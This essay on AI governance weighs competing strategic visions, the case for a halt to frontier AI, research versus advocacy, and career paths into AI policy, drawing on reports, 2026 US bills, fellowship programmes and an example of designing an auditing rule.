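People can improve a policy measure and still be pursuing the wrong aim. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue that the right policy aims depend greatly on one's "strategic vision", a view of how the world could safely get through the arrival of powerful AI. They describe nine such visions, which differ in how much governments should be involved, how many organisations should build the most advanced systems and how the great powers would relate to each other. Delaney and colleagues rate each vision for feasibility and for how well it would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, wars arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group.

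Their comparison also supports the best reply, which is that people can work on some aims without first agreeing which vision is right. Better cybersecurity at AI companies, for example, is desirable on almost all of the visions, but a bigger American lead over China looks less valuable on those that try to preserve a balance of power. Anderljung's 2022 advice amounts to preferring aims like cybersecurity.

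The bills of December 2026 show the limits of that advice. Almost anyone would want to know what a model can do before its release, whatever they think should happen afterwards. But one of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. People who mainly fear losing control of AI will want that power to exist, while those who think safety depends on America staying ahead may see it as a danger in itself. Good drafting can make such a limit clearer and easier to enforce, but it can't settle whether there should be one.

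People who share an aim can still disagree about the details of a policy. Nearly everyone wants companies to protect their models from theft, but a security standard strict enough to rule out publishing weights would be a serious loss to anyone who wants capable AI to be available to as many people as possible.

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht describes a departure from the goal that AI policy had long taken for granted, which was for a few developers to build powerful systems under government oversight and align them with society's preferences. Newer proposals aim to spread AI's power and benefits instead. Their proponents would build tools that make workers more capable rather than replace them, prepare for the economic effects, and give citizens more say over institutions. If their goal is better, years of careful work on licensing a few large developers may have helped to entrench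 the wrong arrangement.

Leicht attributes the change to powerful incentives that worked against the older approach. Companies want to release products quickly, armed forces want models that don't refuse orders, and governments want their own industry to win. As a result, in Leicht's view, most attempts at policy failed. That verdict now looks too bleak, given the laws in three American states and the European code, but those laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do and leave them free to decide what to build.

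Leicht acknowledges obstacles to the decentralised proposals. Businesses will drop the human from a human-AI team once the human slows it down, as happened quickly in chess, and governments dislike giving up control over a technology they consider strategic. Leicht advises the newer school to run small experiments that show its ideas working, and to separate civilian uses of AI from military ones. Both tasks need people who can design a concrete programme, so a defender of policy design can say that Leicht's critique changes which policies to work on but not the method. That defence still concedes the main point, that somebody has to keep asking which policies are worth improving.

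Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, has made a broader case for such work. In 2025 two of its researchers, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They wrote that solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because societies would also face questions such as how to prevent AI-assisted coups, what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space. They accepted that some of these questions could wait until better AI could help answer them, but said other decisions might come too early for that, or close off options before anyone had thought them through.

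Anderljung's narrower question is little help here, since no ministry is drafting a bill on who owns asteroids. Detailed plans for space law would probably be wasted because they have no user yet, as Dafoe warned about blueprints made years in advance. That objection is weaker for research on coups, because the safeguards would have to go into military procurement rules and company controls that people are writing now. The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser complained in 2020 that the field lacked "strategic clarity", and the disputes over these visions suggest that it still does.

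### The case for a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, think it very likely that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. In May 2025 two of them, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compared four courses the world could take: an internationally coordinated halt, an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. They favoured building the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then halting it. Later that year MIRI published a draft international agreement that would limit the size of training runs, restrict some kinds of research and have inspectors keep track of AI chips.

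From this point of view, a licensing regime is too weak even if it works as written. Nobody yet knows how to test whether a system more capable than its testers is safe, so a regulator could approve a fatal model in good faith. Better-drafted tests might even do harm by making people comfortable with continuing development.

Yet MIRI's draft agreement is itself detailed policy design. A halt needs definitions of forbidden training, inspectors whom rival governments will admit and a response to cheating, and it would fail for the same ordinary reasons as any other law. Chip registers and trained inspectors would be useful under either a halt or a licensing regime.

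Halt advocates reject Anderljung's way of choosing X, which starts from what governments and companies are prepared to do. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, changing what they are prepared to do matters most, and improving the measures they already like could use up scarce time. Winter and Bullock answered in April 2026 that a treaty against frontier AI development had "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". That still looks right about a treaty, but the SAFE draft, which would limit the pace of AI progress, appeared less than eight months later with a Republican among its three House sponsors. Judgements about what is politically possible have been going out of date almost as fast as judgements about the technology, which weakens the case for basing the field's priorities on them.

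### Research or advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, accepted that the field should concentrate on concrete policy. But in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2025, he argued that donors were funding far too much research and far too little advocacy. In his view, researchers had already recommended plenty of sensible measures, but many of these still needed someone to turn them into the text of a bill and persuade legislators to vote for it. Green-Lowe had an interest in this conclusion, since he was asking for donations to his own group at the time.

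Much of what happened in Congress in 2026 fits his account. In June the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Trahan had a revised bill that left stronger state laws in place, and Hashim and colleagues called the absence of such overrides from all three bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That shift is hard to credit to a research finding. Warner's bill met an objection on the Senate floor that more analysis would probably not have removed.

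The best answer is that advocates need something specific to ask for, and specific requests differ greatly. Under the SAFE draft, government staff would test models inside the companies, whereas the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave testing to independent organisations. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Anyone lobbying for "an AI safety law" has to know before the negotiation starts whether to focus on the delay, on who does the testing or on something else.

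The September accord is an example of what pressure can achieve without much detail behind it. The six companies promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

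## What the shift means for careers in AI governance

How people should prepare to work in AI governance depends partly on whether anyone knows which goals are worth pursuing. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thought hardly anyone did. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with the field's veterans, who agreed on very little, not even on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

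He therefore advised people to experiment, find out what they were good at and build career capital, the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that would make them more useful in later jobs. One good option was to earn credibility through "many years of dedicated service" and use it once it became clearer what to do. He suggested preparing for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the most important decisions.

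The reasoning is that if you don't know which policy is good, a reputation that would help you promote any of them is worth more than expertise in one. But the big decisions might come before you are senior enough to affect them. Muehlhauser guessed that a crunch time this century would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. Someone who started in 2021 and took ten years to become senior would be too late for a short crunch time that began in 2025. It might also never become clear which policies are good. Muehlhauser said that several people, himself included, had tried to work this out through research without obvious success.

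Anderljung told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that it was "go time", and his career advice was accordingly more specific. He said people should care about career capital that suits particular roles and problems, not "just career capital". He thought that building expertise in AI policy would often bring useful general career capital too, because so many policymakers were suddenly interested in AI.

Anderljung's advice assumes that governments will listen to newcomers who understand AI, and that the measures those governments are working on are worth improving. It fails if the measures have the wrong aim, or if so many people follow it that knowledge of AI stops being scarce.

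Anderljung and Muehlhauser disagree less than they seem to. Anderljung said the field had identifiable companies to regulate and governments willing to act, not that it had settled the questions that troubled Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser's advice to build credibility was mainly for the years before the crunch. Someone who thinks the crunch has started can share all his doubts about strategy and still decide to use whatever credibility they have now.

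### Two paths and the ways into them

Anderljung described two career paths. The first leads into policymaking, perhaps to a useful post in the executive branch. People on it often take a relevant and prestigious master's degree, and intern in a congressional office, the European Parliament or the European Commission while they study. The second path, which is closer to his own work, is developing new ideas about what good policy looks like. People do this at think tanks, universities and AI companies, though he wasn't sure the companies would remain a good place for it.

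Anderljung wanted people from many backgrounds, including economics, public policy, technical subjects and, increasingly, psychology and sociology. Many of GovAI's staff had studied philosophy, which he valued because it teaches people to think clearly. He saw room for both professors changing fields in mid-career and recent graduates. He thought graduates who understood the technology could go far in government because so few officials did.

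As ways to enter the field, Anderljung named the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress fellowships in the US, the European Commission's traineeship in the EU, and the Civil Service Fast Stream in the UK. GovAI also ran a three-month fellowship. He also suggested helping political parties with their AI policy.

The American programmes were still recruiting in 2026. Horizon, which places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, took applications for its 2027 cohort until 30 August, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises Horizon's new part-time programme for people such as mid-career professionals who need money and contacts while they move into AI policy.

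TechCongress's Congressional Innovation Fellowship offers technologists with two to six years' experience a placement in Congress from January to October 2027, paying $6,500 a month. Applicants need no background in government, but nearly all must be US citizens. Fellows' work includes preparing hearings and writing legislation. TechCongress has placed 123 fellows, and 30 of them became full-time congressional staff.

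GovAI took applications until 22 November for its 2027 summer fellowships in London and Washington.

### Whether to specialise early

Anderljung's example of specific career capital was an intern in a congressional office who makes their interest in AI known to colleagues. That intern might soon be one of the two people in the office with the most to say about AI policy, and would learn a lot from that.

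80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* is less hopeful about interns, who "won't get to specialise on AI risks" and will probably spend much of their time answering phones. It still recommends interning, for the contacts and the knowledge of how Congress works. It also warns people early in their careers against "tunnel vision" about AI jobs.

Anderljung and 80,000 Hours would therefore both send the same student to Congress. But when a general job offers better training and contacts than an AI job, Anderljung would usually lean towards the AI job and 80,000 Hours towards the general one. If the most important decisions will come within three to five years, however, 80,000 Hours suggests focusing on AI sooner, for example by taking a short master's degree instead of a doctorate, or a fellowship that quickly gives you access to the people making decisions.

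With three serious bills before Congress in December 2026, the shorter timetable looks reasonable. But the bills also make the intern's route harder than it was in 2023, because an office negotiating over an AI bill probably already has somebody who knows the subject. An intern will need to know more to stand out.

The think tank CSET is a good example of specialising before there is demand. It began studying AI export controls and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were interested in AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, its researchers were ready to testify to Congress when interest grew, and its founding director became an adviser to the president. They had picked a subject early, as Anderljung would advise, and spent years building credibility, as Muehlhauser would recommend. But CSET is an example because it succeeded, and the same guide reports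 that several experts warn that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless.

### Who is hiring

GovAI's growth is one sign of demand. In November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington and hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. That summer it had advertised for someone to lead the team, with a standard salary of $170,000 to $205,000 and no minimum experience requirement. The advertisement, *Head of US Policy*, calls the lack of a dedicated leader the "largest constraint" on GovAI's plans for the office.

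Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, or more than 200 for each of that year's roughly 80 places. GovAI also reports growing demand for people to handle operations and communications, manage research and programmes, and deal with policymakers. It added a fellowship track for such work in 2026. A good manager or event organiser may therefore have better prospects than another promising researcher.

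The fellows' projects are more varied than Anderljung's description of the field suggests. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) says that some fellows moved into entirely new subjects. One of them, Calvin Duff, had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, including a posting in Hong Kong. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* says he used the fellowship to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. That could help a government judge what China might agree to, but it doesn't improve any particular policy measure. GovAI's recent American research, on subjects such as AI's effect on jobs and the cost of building data centres, also consists largely of finding facts that could inform many policies.

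*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that non-technical AI safety, which includes governance and advocacy, had grown from the equivalent of 100 full-time workers in 2022 to about 500. A reader replied that it left out dozens of organisations, so the real number is probably higher. Even so, GovAI's fellowships alone drew 36 applications in 2025 for every job in that estimate.

None of this is strong evidence of what the field needs. A vacancy shows what one employer lacks and can pay for, and GovAI has an interest in describing its own expansion as important. 80,000 Hours aims to steer people into careers like these, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the employers it recommends. GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of its former fellows had longer-term jobs in AI governance a year later. But it chooses fellows from a huge pool, and many would probably have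 found such jobs anyway. Learning what the field needs would require comparing what different kinds of work achieve, which is much harder than counting vacancies.

### Three professions and one rule

Suppose a legislature has decided that large AI developers must hire outside auditors to check their safety claims, and asks a lawyer, an economist and a machine-learning engineer to help write the rule.

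The lawyer would start by defining "outside" to exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company or hopes to work there soon. The rule needs deadlines for both hiring the auditor and delivering the report. It also has to give the auditor a right to see confidential documents, protect the company's trade secrets and state what a regulator may do if the audit finds problems. The lawyer would also check that the agency in charge has the power to do all this, since a court might otherwise strike the rule down.

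An economist would try to remove auditors' incentive to go easy on the developers that pay them. The government could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. It could also have a different firm repeat some audits without warning. To test whether this worked, the economist could randomly assign auditors to different payment schemes and compare how many problems they found.

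The engineer would ask what an auditor can check. A company might change a model after the audit, so the rule has to specify how large a change requires a new audit. Auditors may need to train the model further to find out what it can do without its safeguards, and the engineer would have to arrange this without letting anyone copy the weights.

Their advice will sometimes conflict. The economist may want to change auditors often so they don't grow too friendly with the company, while the engineer knows that a new auditor might need months to understand the company's systems. One person can sometimes see both sides. Patricia Paskov of AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside auditing of AI, has degrees in economics and has built machine-learning models and designed large randomised trials, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*.

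Even a team that resolved all these conflicts would need a strategist to say what the audit is for. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse a model, auditors should concentrate on what it can do when it goes on sale. If companies might lose control of their systems, auditors need to examine the models that staff use internally, perhaps months before release. If the worry is that a few executives could gain too much power, auditors should find out who can give a model secret instructions. The strategist also has to decide whether an audit should only inform the public or be able to stop a release, and judge whether a favourable report might encourage companies to build something nobody should build yet.

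Muehlhauser advised would-be strategists to work first in government or at a leading AI company, ideally both, to learn what such institutions can do. Helping to write an audit rule would be good training. A young person who hopes to work on strategy may therefore want much the same first job as one who hopes to draft laws.

### Work that AI can do

AI systems already do some of this work. Dean Ball told Wiblin in September 2025 that while drafting the American AI Action Plan, he would ask a model for "a comprehensive menu of every statutory lever" he could use on an issue. A statutory lever is a power that existing law gives the government. He said models were really good at this, but thought many experts were too proud to ask them.

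Ball said the young government staffers he knew all took advice from AI models, often through personal accounts, because freedom of information laws might let the public request what they typed into an official one. Some used the models to draft statutes. The models handled standard clauses well but made mistakes when simply asked for a whole statute. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so those failures are a poor guide to what they can draft now.

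GovAI's researchers helped to measure the effect of AI tools on legal work in a randomised trial. The tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks they tested. If the quality stayed the same, a task that used to take eight hours would take about six hours at the low end and about three hours and 20 minutes at the high end.

Surveying existing law is the sort of task senior officials give to junior ones, so if models do it, employers may need fewer juniors or expect more from each. Juniors may also miss out on the practice that teaches people to notice a bad clause. They will still have to check what the model produces, and someone will have to persuade a committee to accept it. As drafting takes less effort, choosing what to draft becomes a larger part of the job, which favours people who have thought about strategy. That advantage may not last, since models can help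 with strategy too. Ball expected governments to adopt AI slowly, partly because of rules on budgets and data, so junior officials may have a few more years than junior lawyers at firms before their work changes.

### When the politics changes

Specific knowledge can also lose its value suddenly. An official who had specialised in the reporting rule in President Biden's AI order lost that specialty when President Trump revoked the order. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that its recommendations about agencies go out of date quickly because departments reorganise and key people change. It also notes that a new federal law could override work done in the states, but it still recommends state jobs because states act faster and fewer people compete for the posts.

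A problem can change even when the law stays in force. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the larger threat. Someone who knew only the prescribing rules would have been little help with fentanyl. An AI specialist who knows only training-compute thresholds could be just as little help if the main risks from AI change.

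Party politics makes this worse. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and even a past donation can keep someone out of posts under the other party. Career civil servants keep their jobs when a new president takes office, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against a junior civil service post as a first step because promotion is slow.

Some knowledge stays useful through these changes more than the rest. A person who has worked out how to define an independent auditor, or what access a safety test requires, can use most of that work in a state law, a federal bill or a company's own policy. Friendships with one party's staff are useful mainly while that party is in power.
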